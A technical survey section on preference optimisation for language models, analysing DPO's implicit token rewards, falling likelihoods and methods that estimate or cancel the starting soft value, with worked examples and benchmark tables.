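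In principle, the reward alone can't improve on DPO if β_1 = β_2 = β, because the objective is then −β KL(π ‖ π_dpo), and its optimum is the DPO model that PPO was supposed to improve. Zhong and colleagues allow different coefficients and add the score of a separate reward model at the last token. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 21.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 15.6% for ordinary PPO and 13.8% for DPO. The extra reward model and training on newly generated responses may account for part of this gain.

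### Altered summaries and beam search

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment to individual tokens in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They inserted errors into correct summaries and coloured each token by its implicit reward. One post asked whether to negotiate a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. The altered summary mentioned an offer of 250k and a management position. The tokens for both errors stood out, while the rest kept similar values. In two more examples, the colours highlighted "busted knee" in a summary about a runner with shin splints and "iPhone" in one about choosing a video camera.

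This is expected if the log-ratios approximate advantages, since a factual error lowers the quality of any summary that contains it. But the evidence is a few examples, without a count of errors left uncoloured or correct tokens coloured by mistake. The researchers describe the result as qualitative and ask for a larger study.

The beam-search results described earlier came from the same model. That test used 256 prompts, so sampling error was about three percentage points. The researchers repeated it with three values of β. The drop in win rate beyond five candidates is more notable because GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer summaries.

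The search results can't confirm any particular token rewards, because the search would select the same summaries under any equivalent assignment. A partial response's ranking score includes the reward so far and the soft value of the text reached. Shaping adds Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_0) to the reward so far and subtracts Φ(s_t) from the soft value, so every candidate's score changes by the same −Φ(s_0).

### Later tests of token credit

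In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later found less convincing highlights when they coloured two answers to a school mathematics problem by a DPO model's log-ratios. Line breaks received large rewards in both the correct and the incorrect answer, while key amounts such as "$7" and "$133" received little. They say the likely causes are that a poorly trained model can assign a high probability to a wrong token and that dividing by the reference model's probabilities can produce extreme values.

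One proposed alternative is a separate network that scores tokens without also having to generate text. PPO with these scores averaged 5.85 points higher accuracy on mathematics problems than PPO with one score per response. The response-level reward model was sometimes better at picking the preferred answer, but training with it produced worse policies. So a model's accuracy at comparing complete responses is a poor guide to how well it assigns credit to individual tokens.

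Pairwise comparisons don't determine the new network's token scores either. The loss compares the average token scores of two responses, and moving score from one token to another within a response leaves its average unchanged. As shown earlier, averaging also leaves a multiple of V*(s_0) in the comparison whenever the responses differ in length. Chen and colleagues derive this term correctly, but then replace it and several others with a single constant, although it varies with the prompt and the two lengths.

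*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with its variant DPO-BMC. In one pair of responses, DPO-BMC gave higher rewards to important phrases such as "descending order" and penalised wrong tokens more effectively. The paper's numerical results are for complete responses. On held-out pairs, DPO-BMC ranked the preferred response higher 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for DPO. A model can improve on this measure without assigning credit to tokens more accurately.

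#### Credit that changes during training

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue that highlights such as the line breaks come from models early in training. They tracked the size of every token's log-ratio during DPO training and found that the most important tokens early on overlapped only 56% with the most important ones later. The ranking also grew steadily more similar to that of the final checkpoint.

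The low overlap is good evidence that credit computed early goes out of date. The growing similarity is weaker evidence that credit becomes correct, because the comparison is with the final checkpoint of the same run, so similarity must reach 100% at the end whether or not the final ranking is correct.

Zhao and colleagues' method, Se-DPO, recomputes a weight for each token throughout training. A small network sets the weight from the size of the log-ratio and the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities. Log-ratios fluctuate more where this entropy is high. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that shaping makes token rewards non-unique and that unequal weights leave uncancelled normalizers in the loss. They adopt the log-ratio as the token reward by convention.

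Their loss also doesn't match their derivation. The derivation gives a token with more credit c_t a smaller penalty, β/c_t, so that the policy can depart further from the reference model there. Solving their equation for the reward then multiplies the log-ratio in the comparison by β/c_t. The loss instead multiplies it by β · c_t, which corresponds to a larger penalty on the tokens where the policy was meant to have more freedom.

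For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and one of two reward models, Se-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 36.2% to 43.3%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. Token weights computed once and frozen gave only 41.2% and 38.3% on the first two tests, so updating the weights matters. These scores don't show whether the weights match the tokens that determined the judges' choices.

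#### A preference at every token

One can also assume the missing information. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this by applying a separate Bradley–Terry model at each position. Each model compares the next token of the preferred response with the next token of the rejected response, each conditioned on the earlier text of its own response. A token's score is either its average future reward under the reference model or the corresponding advantage.

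After the first position, the two tokens usually follow different texts, so the normalizers of those texts don't cancel. The method, called TBPO, has two versions that correct for this. One trains a small additional network to predict log Z for each partial response, and the other replaces log Z with a KL divergence, as Zeng and colleagues did in their token-level variant of DPO. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with enough capacity, the exact loss recovers the optimal policy for their objective, which Zeng and colleagues also used.

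The data still contain only one judgement per pair of responses. When AA is compared with BB in the tree, the average future reward is 1.040 after a first A and 0.402 after a first B, so A wins the first position with probability 0.65. At the second position, the rewards are log 4 and 0, so A wins with probability 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the probabilities for each position to get those for whole responses, which gives AA a 52% chance of winning and BB a 7% chance. In the remaining 41% of cases, each response wins one position, and a single label for the pair can't record that outcome. Judges who compare returns would choose AA 80% of the time.

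Nguyen and colleagues describe the model as a surrogate derived from preferences between complete responses. On six tests of general ability, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 70.4 and 70.5 with the two versions of TBPO, compared with 66.2 for DPO. On 200 dialogue prompts, the TBPO models had the highest win rates and wrote shorter answers than models trained with the other methods. The two versions scored almost the same, so how the correction is estimated seems to matter little.

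#### Positive log-ratios as a sign of risk

A token's log-ratio can be misread because the token appears in a rejected response. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) treat unusually large positive log-ratios in rejected responses as signs of risk and penalize those tokens increasingly during training. They report win rates of 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 64.1% on Arena-Hard, relative gains over DPO of 10.6% and 12.9%.

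Under the optimal policy, however, a positive log-ratio marks a token that improves the prospects of the response. Suppose judges prefer AA to AB. In AB, only the first A has a positive log-ratio. The preferred response also contains that A, and the optimal policy should choose it more often. The mistake is the final B, which has a negative log-ratio. The penalty may still help during training, when a positive log-ratio on a bad token can reflect an error the policy hasn't yet corrected.

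### Why likelihoods fall

DPO increases the gap between the log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses, but it often does so while both responses become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an identity. Average the implicit reward over text sampled from the reference model:

E_ref[β log(π/π_ref)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is zero when training starts at the reference model and negative once the policy differs from that model. The average must therefore fall for any policy that moves away from the reference model, whether the policy is good or bad.

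The identity covers preferred and rejected responses together. To see what happens to each group, suppose that the reference model writes both responses in every pair, that judges choose by return, and that training reaches the optimal policy. For the tree, the average log-ratios are then:

| β | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.014 | −0.018 | −0.002 |
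| 1 | −0.010 | −0.332 | −0.171 |
| 0.1 | −4.61 | −7.84 | −6.22 |

Preferred responses become slightly more likely at β = 10 and much less likely at β = 0.1, where the optimal policy puts most of its probability on BA. Many of the preferred responses are only better than the alternative they were compared with, so their likelihood can fall even when the model is perfectly trained.

Rafailov and colleagues make a stronger argument for the common case in which the reference model is fine-tuned only on the preferred responses. If the model reproduces their distribution exactly, the average in the identity is taken over preferred responses, so their likelihood must fall on average. A real model fits the distribution only approximately, and even an exact fit would not determine whether the likelihood of any single response falls. Their experimental results are consistent with the argument. The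 implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined when the reference model was fine-tuned this way. Without this fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

The identity doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, and comparisons may not either. Suppose the data for the tree compare only AA and BB, and judges choose AA 80% of the time. The reference model gives both a probability of 0.30, so the loss is lowest whenever AA is four times as likely as BB. The optimal policy satisfies this with probabilities of 0.462 and 0.115. A policy with 0.08 and 0.02 has the same loss, although it gives the other two responses a total of 0.90. Comparisons that connected all four responses would rule out this second policy, but preference datasets often contain just one pair per prompt.

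### Preserving the probability of a pair

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the falling likelihoods to this lack of information about other responses. In its example, responses A, B and C have likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training uses only a preference for B over A. The likelihoods of A and B both drop while C's stays at 0.3, so C becomes more probable when all three are divided by their new, smaller total.

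A language model can't reach this intermediate state. Its softmax keeps the total at one throughout training, as Im and colleagues themselves point out, so the missing constraint isn't normalization as such. What the loss leaves out is the total probability of the two responses it compares. They add a penalty for changing that total:

λ · ( log[ (π̄_θ(y_w|x) + π̄_θ(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x)) ] )²

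Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and π̄ is the probability of a response raised to the power 1/length. The exponent keeps long responses from having negligible weight. The same paper also averages the log-ratios in the DPO loss over tokens and calls the result N-DPO.

The penalty doesn't follow from the original objective. In the tree, the optimal policy raises the total probability of AA and BA from 0.40 to 0.65 and lowers that of AB and BB from 0.60 to 0.35. Keeping either total fixed would oppose this correct change. The length adjustment also stops the penalty from preserving total probability. After adjustment, the four reference probabilities in the tree add up to 1.96 instead of 1.

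In practice, the penalty helped. Im and colleagues trained three models for one pass over UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They also measured how far average scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning moved from those of the reference model:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO | Change in test average, DPO | Change in test average, N-DPO |
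|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 23.66 | 25.48 | −2.80 | −0.98 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.72 | 24.97 | −3.25 | +3.04 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.96 | 9.88 | −1.58 | +0.72 |

The paper's text gives Llama's relative gain on AlpacaEval 2 as more than 20%, but these scores imply 15%. Removing the penalty while keeping the averaging lowered the AlpacaEval results, so the improvement doesn't come from averaging alone.

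The paper also shows that a few tokens cause much of the fall. After DPO training of the Llama model, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10, so that token had become about 22,000 times less likely. N-DPO moved these extremes closer to zero and changed the other tokens little. Im and colleagues trace the extremes to the gradient of a log-probability, which is inversely proportional to the token's probability and so can be very large for unlikely tokens. This is another reason to be cautious about token credit, since a large negative log-ratio may partly reflect how unlikely the token already was.

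Im and colleagues also tested two methods that directly encourage a high likelihood for preferred responses. One adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on those responses to the DPO loss, and the other, DPOP, penalises any fall in their likelihood. Both scored below plain DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with all three models. For Llama, the scores were 4.12 and 15.92, against 21.72 for DPO, so preventing the fall doesn't by itself produce better answers.

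## Methods that estimate the starting value instead of cancelling it

Comparisons between responses to one prompt can't determine the starting value, but numerical rewards can. If a program can score every response, for instance by checking a mathematics answer, the telescoping sum gives a training target for a single response:

β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = R(y) − V*(s_0)

For AA in the tree with A and B, the target is 0.431. Nothing needs to cancel, so one response is enough. The natural loss is the squared error

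( β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − (R(y) − V̂) )²

where V̂ is an estimate of V*(s_0). If the estimate is exact, π* has zero loss on every response, whoever wrote it.

### What an error in the estimate does

Let e be the error, V̂ − V*(s_0). Using the identity to replace R(y) turns the loss into

( β log[π_θ(y|x)/π*(y|x)] + e )²

If e isn't zero, no policy can reach zero loss on every response. Each response would need exp(−e/β) times its optimal probability, and the probabilities would then not add up to one.

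The harm from this error depends on where the training responses come from. Suppose the model being trained has just written them. The part of the gradient that contains the error is 2βe times the gradient of log π_θ(y|x). Over responses drawn from π_θ, the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) averages zero, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. The rest of the gradient reduces KL(π_θ ‖ π*) and so improves the original objective. The error makes individual steps noisier but doesn't change their average direction. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* proves this for log-linear policies, and the same argument works for any policy with a differentiable log-probability.

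With a fixed set of responses from another source, the error changes the result. The table shows the policy that minimises the loss in the tree when all training responses come from the reference model:

| Estimate V̂ | AA | AB | BA | BB | Score below the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too low | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| Exact | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 too high | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.048 |

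If the estimate of the starting value is too low, every target is too high. The average log-ratio over the reference model's responses is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so fitting these targets keeps the policy too close to the reference model. An estimate that is too high moves the policy too far away and puts too much probability on BA, the response with the highest reward.

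### Averaging over eight reference responses

The method in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, called A*-PO, has two stages. Before training, the reference model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the program computes

V̂ = β log( (1/8) Σ_i exp(R(y_i)/β) )

During training, the current model writes one new response per prompt, and the squared loss compares that response's log-ratio with R(y) − V̂. The first stage requires no gradients and runs in parallel on fast generation software. The second stage needs no critic.

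The rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the exact value is again β log(1 − p + p · exp(1/β)), where p is the reference model's success rate. The estimate replaces p with the fraction of correct samples. Because the logarithm curves downward, the estimate is too low on average, and this bias can be large when p is small. At p = 0.05, all eight samples are wrong 66% of the time, which makes the estimate zero:

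| β | Exact value | Estimate with no correct sample | Estimate with one correct sample | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.110 |
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0 | 0.792 | 0.271 |

The paper bounds the error in the estimated starting value by β times the error in the estimated success rate, times the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/p_min, where p_min is the lowest success rate on any prompt. The 1/p_min part doesn't hold for small samples. If p = p_min = 0.05, β = 0.001 and all eight samples are wrong, the error is 0.997, but the bound is 0.001. The proof uses the slope of the logarithm at a point between the true and estimated success rates, and that slope can be much larger than 1/p_min when the point is near zero. The bound would hold, up to a constant, with enough samples to keep the estimated rate from falling far below the true one.

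#### Two values of β

In the experiments, A*-PO uses β = 1/2 for the estimate and β = 0.001 for training. The larger value gives a smoother estimate, and the smaller one constrains reward maximization less. But V* depends on β. At p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.717 for β = 1/2 and 0.999 for β = 0.001, so the estimate in the training loss is not the optimal value of the objective being trained. Reaching zero loss would require every response to be exp(282) times as likely as under the optimal policy.

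Training still works because the responses come from the current model, or a slightly older one when two updates use the same batch. The wrong value acts as a baseline, a number that policy-gradient methods subtract from the reward to reduce noise, so it doesn't bias the average step.

For that purpose, 0.717 is better than the exact value. At the start, all log-ratios are zero, so the update gives a correct answer a weight of 1 − 0.717 = 0.283 and a wrong one a weight of −0.717. With the exact value, these weights would be about 0.001 and −0.999, and nearly all the learning would come from wrong answers. The mean squared weight is a rough measure of noise if the gradients of right and wrong answers are about equally large. It is 0.30 with the baseline of 0.717 and 0.50 with the exact value. Once the model answers 75% of the time correctly, it is 0.189 and 0.250 respectively, and the lowest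 value possible with any baseline is 0.188.

The ablations fit this interpretation. With a 3-billion-parameter model, raising the number of reference samples from 1 toward 32 improved the training reward almost steadily, while accuracy levelled off at about eight samples. Using fewer samples makes the baseline noisier. Lowering the first β from infinity, where V̂ is the average reward, also helped down to 1/8. The researchers suggest that smaller values would produce estimates the model can't realistically achieve. An exact starting value for β = 0.001 would be such an estimate.

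#### Results on mathematics

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | Hours | Peak GPU memory | KL from reference | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 62.8 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 39.6 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 | 74.4 | 30.9 | 34.0 | 55.5 |
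| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 | 73.2 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 55.9 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 | 74.6 | 34.6 | 34.7 | 56.9 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 | 76.2 | 34.6 | 34.3 | 56.3 |

The time savings are clearer than the accuracy gain. MATH500 has 500 problems, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points per score. GRPO also had only two responses per prompt, so its baseline was crude. The low divergence may partly reflect the settings, since PPO and GRPO had a KL penalty one-tenth as strong and an entropy bonus.

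With responses of up to 16,384 tokens, A*-PO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO.

The reference samples also identify prompts that are probably too hard. Dropping prompts with eight wrong answers cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy on MATH500. This loses little at first, because when V̂ is zero, a wrong answer has a target of zero, which an untrained policy already meets.

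### Training on responses from other sources

*Soft Policy Optimization* uses 800 reference responses per prompt, a hundred times as many. The accuracy of the estimate matters more here because the method also trains on responses that the current model didn't write. These include samples from earlier training runs, solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model and programs written by people. The task is competitive programming, with a reward of 0 for a program that passes all tests and −1 for one that fails.

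β is 1/log(100,000), or about 0.087, so a failure counts 100,000 times less than a success in the average of exponentials. Suppose that the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The starting value is then −0.60, and the target for a correct program corresponds to making it 990 times as likely. But all 800 samples fail 45% of the time, in which case the estimate is −1 and the target corresponds to a factor of 100,000. Correct programs have a total probability of 0.001, so no policy could meet that target for all of them.

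The starting value also prevents training from rewarding a model for what it already does. If the reference model always solves a problem, V* equals the reward, so the target log-ratio is zero. Earlier work trained log-ratios on whether each response was correct, without estimating the starting value. *Soft Policy Optimization* suggests that this omission and a different loss explain why its models generated poor responses.

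In the main comparison, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for 100,000 steps. They measured pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten programs is correct, and pass@1, the chance that a single program is correct. Pass@10 rose steadily with the new method and fell somewhat with PPO, as the PPO-trained model soon began repeating the same solution to a problem. Replacing half the new responses with stored ones improved pass@10 further. However, PPO did better on pass@1, scoring 8.4%, compared with 6.3% for the new method with stored responses and 6.0% without them.

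The new method also trained about 85% faster because it tolerates older data. It sent updated weights to the machines that generate responses every ten batches, while PPO had to send them after every batch.

The same sampling can estimate the soft value of an unfinished program. The researchers searched correct programs for tokens where the chance of success changes sharply, sampled ten completions from each of those tokens, and used the results as extra targets. This significantly improved performance. Adding the completions as ordinary training examples didn't help, so the gain came from the intermediate values.

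### Reading the value from the logits

A language model's logits at the prompt contain a free constant, which doesn't affect the probabilities and so could store V̂. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use it for the starting value:

V_θ(s_0) = β log Σ_a exp(logit_θ(s_0,a))

Their loss, multiplied by β² to match the notation here, is

( V_θ(s_0) + β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − R(y) )²

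Training adjusts the policy and the value together. The loss is the trajectory-balance loss with log Z computed from the logits instead of learned as a separate parameter, so zero loss on every response again means that the policy is π* and V_θ(s_0) is V*(s_0). The logits at each later state are still determined only up to an additive constant, because after the first token the loss uses only log-probabilities.

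A single response isn't enough to determine how much of its reward to attribute to the starting value and how much to the policy. If a response has a reward of 1 and a log-ratio of zero, setting V_θ(s_0) to 1 makes the loss zero without changing the policy. Determining the split requires other responses to the same prompt or to similar ones.

When the current policy generates the responses, as in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the average gradient has two parts. One is the usual policy gradient, which doesn't depend on V_θ. The other moves V_θ(s_0) toward the current policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. So V_θ(s_0) behaves like PPO's critic and becomes the optimal value only if the policy becomes optimal.

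The required logits are large. The experiments use β = 0.002, so V*/β is about 499 for a prompt that the reference model answers correctly half the time, and the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits would have to reach that value. The theory permits logits of order 1/β, but whether the trained networks came close to the required value can't be inferred from benchmark scores.

#### The guarantee and its limits

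Yuan and colleagues prove that minimising the loss leads to a nearly optimal policy even if another policy μ wrote all the training responses. Up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most of order

√( H · C · (β²ε + H²d/n) )

Here H is the maximum number of tokens, n the number of responses, d the number of parameters and ε the remaining optimisation error. C measures how well μ covers what other policies might do. The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimal action values exactly and that its logits are bounded and smooth.

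The proof requires coverage only of each state and action, even though the loss is on whole responses. Yuan and colleagues present this as the way to avoid having to cover whole responses, which becomes exponentially harder as they get longer. In decision processes where many paths lead to the same state, covering each state and action can be far easier. But in text generation a state contains every earlier token, so covering the last state and action means covering the whole response. If the coverage measure C grows by 1% per token, it reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. The theorem is still valid for language models, but it doesn't remove the exponential dependence on length.

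#### Results

The experiments used about 17,400 mathematics problems and compared the new method with PPO, which had one response per prompt, and GRPO, which had four. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Responses per prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.6 | 2.8 | 67.4 | 25.8 |
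| PPO | 1 | 25.4 | 13.2 | 76.4 | 41.9 |
| New method | 1 | 24.1 | 13.2 | 78.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 79.8 | 44.1 |
| New method | 4 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 79.8 | 45.4 |

With equal numbers of responses per prompt, the new method scored about one point higher on average, but PPO scored higher on AIME 2024. With one response per prompt, the method used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast. It also ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO using four responses per prompt, but scored 1.3 points lower.

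Yuan and colleagues also give a reason to train the value and the policy together. In their two-action example, a version that holds the value at its previous estimate while updating the policy gets stuck at a poor solution, but the joint loss leads to the best one.

### A learned value for every partial answer

A developer can also train a network to predict values. Singh and Belilovsky do this in PACT, their method for diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions. A small two-layer network takes the model's internal representation of a partial answer x and predicts f(x), the soft value divided by β. For the fully masked answer, f should equal log Z.

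At each sampled step, the loss compares the summed log-ratios of the newly revealed tokens with the change in f. A second term, the anchor, pulls f toward the final reward:

( log-ratios − f(next) + f(current) )² + Σ ( f(x) − R/β )²

The sum in the second term covers the partial answers before and after the step. For a finished answer, f is fixed at R/β.

The anchor biases f by pulling it toward the average reward instead of the soft value. The experiments use β = 0.1. At that setting, f should be 9.3 for a partial answer that the reference model completes correctly half the time, but the anchor pulls it toward 5 if the current model also succeeds half the time. Singh and Belilovsky accept this bias because targets based on exponentials would range from 1 to about 22,000 and make training very noisy.

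This bias can affect the policy even when the current model generates every answer. An error in f(current) is the same whichever tokens the model reveals, so it averages out like an error in V*(s_0), but an error in f(next) depends on those tokens and doesn't average out. Learning from single steps therefore requires accurate intermediate values, while a loss on complete responses needs only one number per prompt.

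PACT still performed well, raising the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model by 12.0 points on MATH500 and by 55.7 on Countdown, a number puzzle. Its average over four tasks was 3.7 points higher than that of the next best method, although another method scored higher on Countdown and PACT's lead on MATH500 was only about one standard error. On school mathematics, it matched the best accuracy of AGRPO, a method that adapts GRPO to diffusion models, with about half the computation. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, but checkpoints for the main competing methods were chosen in a similar way.

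### Cancelling the value within a group

With numerical rewards, a developer can still cancel V*(s_0). The simplest way is to subtract the regression targets of two responses to one prompt, which leaves

( β log[π_θ(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_2|x)/π_ref(y_2|x)] − (R_1 − R_2) )²

Yuan and colleagues describe this as optimising the difference between the errors of two responses. With more than two responses, one can subtract the average error of the others from each response's error, and the starting value again cancels because it is the same in every error.

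REBEL, one of the methods compared with A*-PO, fits reward differences in this way, with the previous policy as its reference. It averaged 50.2% on the four mathematics tests, compared with 50.3% for A*-PO, so estimating the value brought no clear gain in accuracy. But REBEL has to process two responses at once, which took 99% of GPU memory, compared with 77% for A*-PO. REBEL also took a third longer.

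Choi and colleagues extend the cancellation to partial responses in their method, GN-IVO. For each prompt, the policy from the previous round, π_old, writes K responses with rewards R_1 to R_K. The method picks a random position t and cuts every response there. Let ρ_i be the probability of the i-th prefix under π_θ divided by its probability under π_old. The loss is

−Σ_i w_i · log( ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j ), with w_i = exp(R_i/β) / Σ_j exp(R_j/β)

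Under the optimal policy, exp(soft value/β) is proportional to ρ_i by the prefix identity. The factor Z(x) is the same for every response in the group, so dividing by the sum cancels it. Responses with higher rewards have larger weights, so training makes their prefixes more likely relative to the others.

For two complete responses, this is the DPO loss with β moved from the log-ratios to the rewards and the recorded choice replaced by a probability, σ((R_1 − R_2)/β). Unlike a judge's choice of the better response, this probability also reflects how much better that response is.

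Choi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and capacity, their objective recovers the soft value of every prefix up to a constant that is the same for all prefixes of that length and doesn't affect the policy. But the proof uses the weights exp(R_i/β) without dividing them by their sum. They add the division for stability, and it doesn't change the optimum for complete responses but introduces a bias for partial ones.

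The tree shows the size of this bias. With groups of two, β = 1 and responses cut after their first token, the unnormalised weights average 3 after A and 2 after B, so A's share should be 0.6. Normalising the weights raises it to 0.641 on average. A policy trained only on these prefixes would start with A 72.8% of the time instead of the optimal 69.2%. The bias shrinks in larger groups, where the sum of the weights varies less relative to its size.

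GN-IVO also updates its reference model, setting π_old to the latest policy after every round. If each round reached its optimum, the policy after n rounds would be optimal for the original reference model with β/n in place of β. The penalty for diverging from the original model therefore weakens as training continues.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They also tested it on assistant dialogues, summaries of Reddit posts and prompts for image generators. They report that the method, which does not use a critic, consistently outperformed strong reinforcement-learning baselines.

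### Data, cost and sensitivity to error

All these methods except DPO need a numerical reward for each response. They differ in how many responses they need at once and in what happens if the starting value is wrong:

| Method | Source of the starting value | Responses per prompt in training | Main extra cost | Effect of an error in the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A*-PO | 8 reference samples | 1, from the current model | Sampling before training | More noise, almost no bias |
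| Soft Policy Optimization | 800 reference samples | 1, from any source | Much more sampling before training | Bias on stored responses |
| Trajectory Bellman residual minimization | Logits at the prompt | 1, from any source | None beyond the reference model | More noise on new responses, bias on stored ones |
| PACT | Small trained network | Several in the experiments, though the loss needs only 1 | An extra pass through the model for each sampled step | Errors at later states bias the policy |
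| GN-IVO | Cancels | 2 or more, from the previous policy | Generating and processing a group | None |
| DPO | Cancels | 2, with a recorded preference | Collecting the preferences | None |

A sampled value also ties the method to one reference model, because replacing that model makes every stored estimate outdated. *Soft Policy Optimization* keeps its reference model fixed for this reason, but predicts that updating it would improve both pass@1 and pass@10. GN-IVO can update its reference model after every round because it stores no values.
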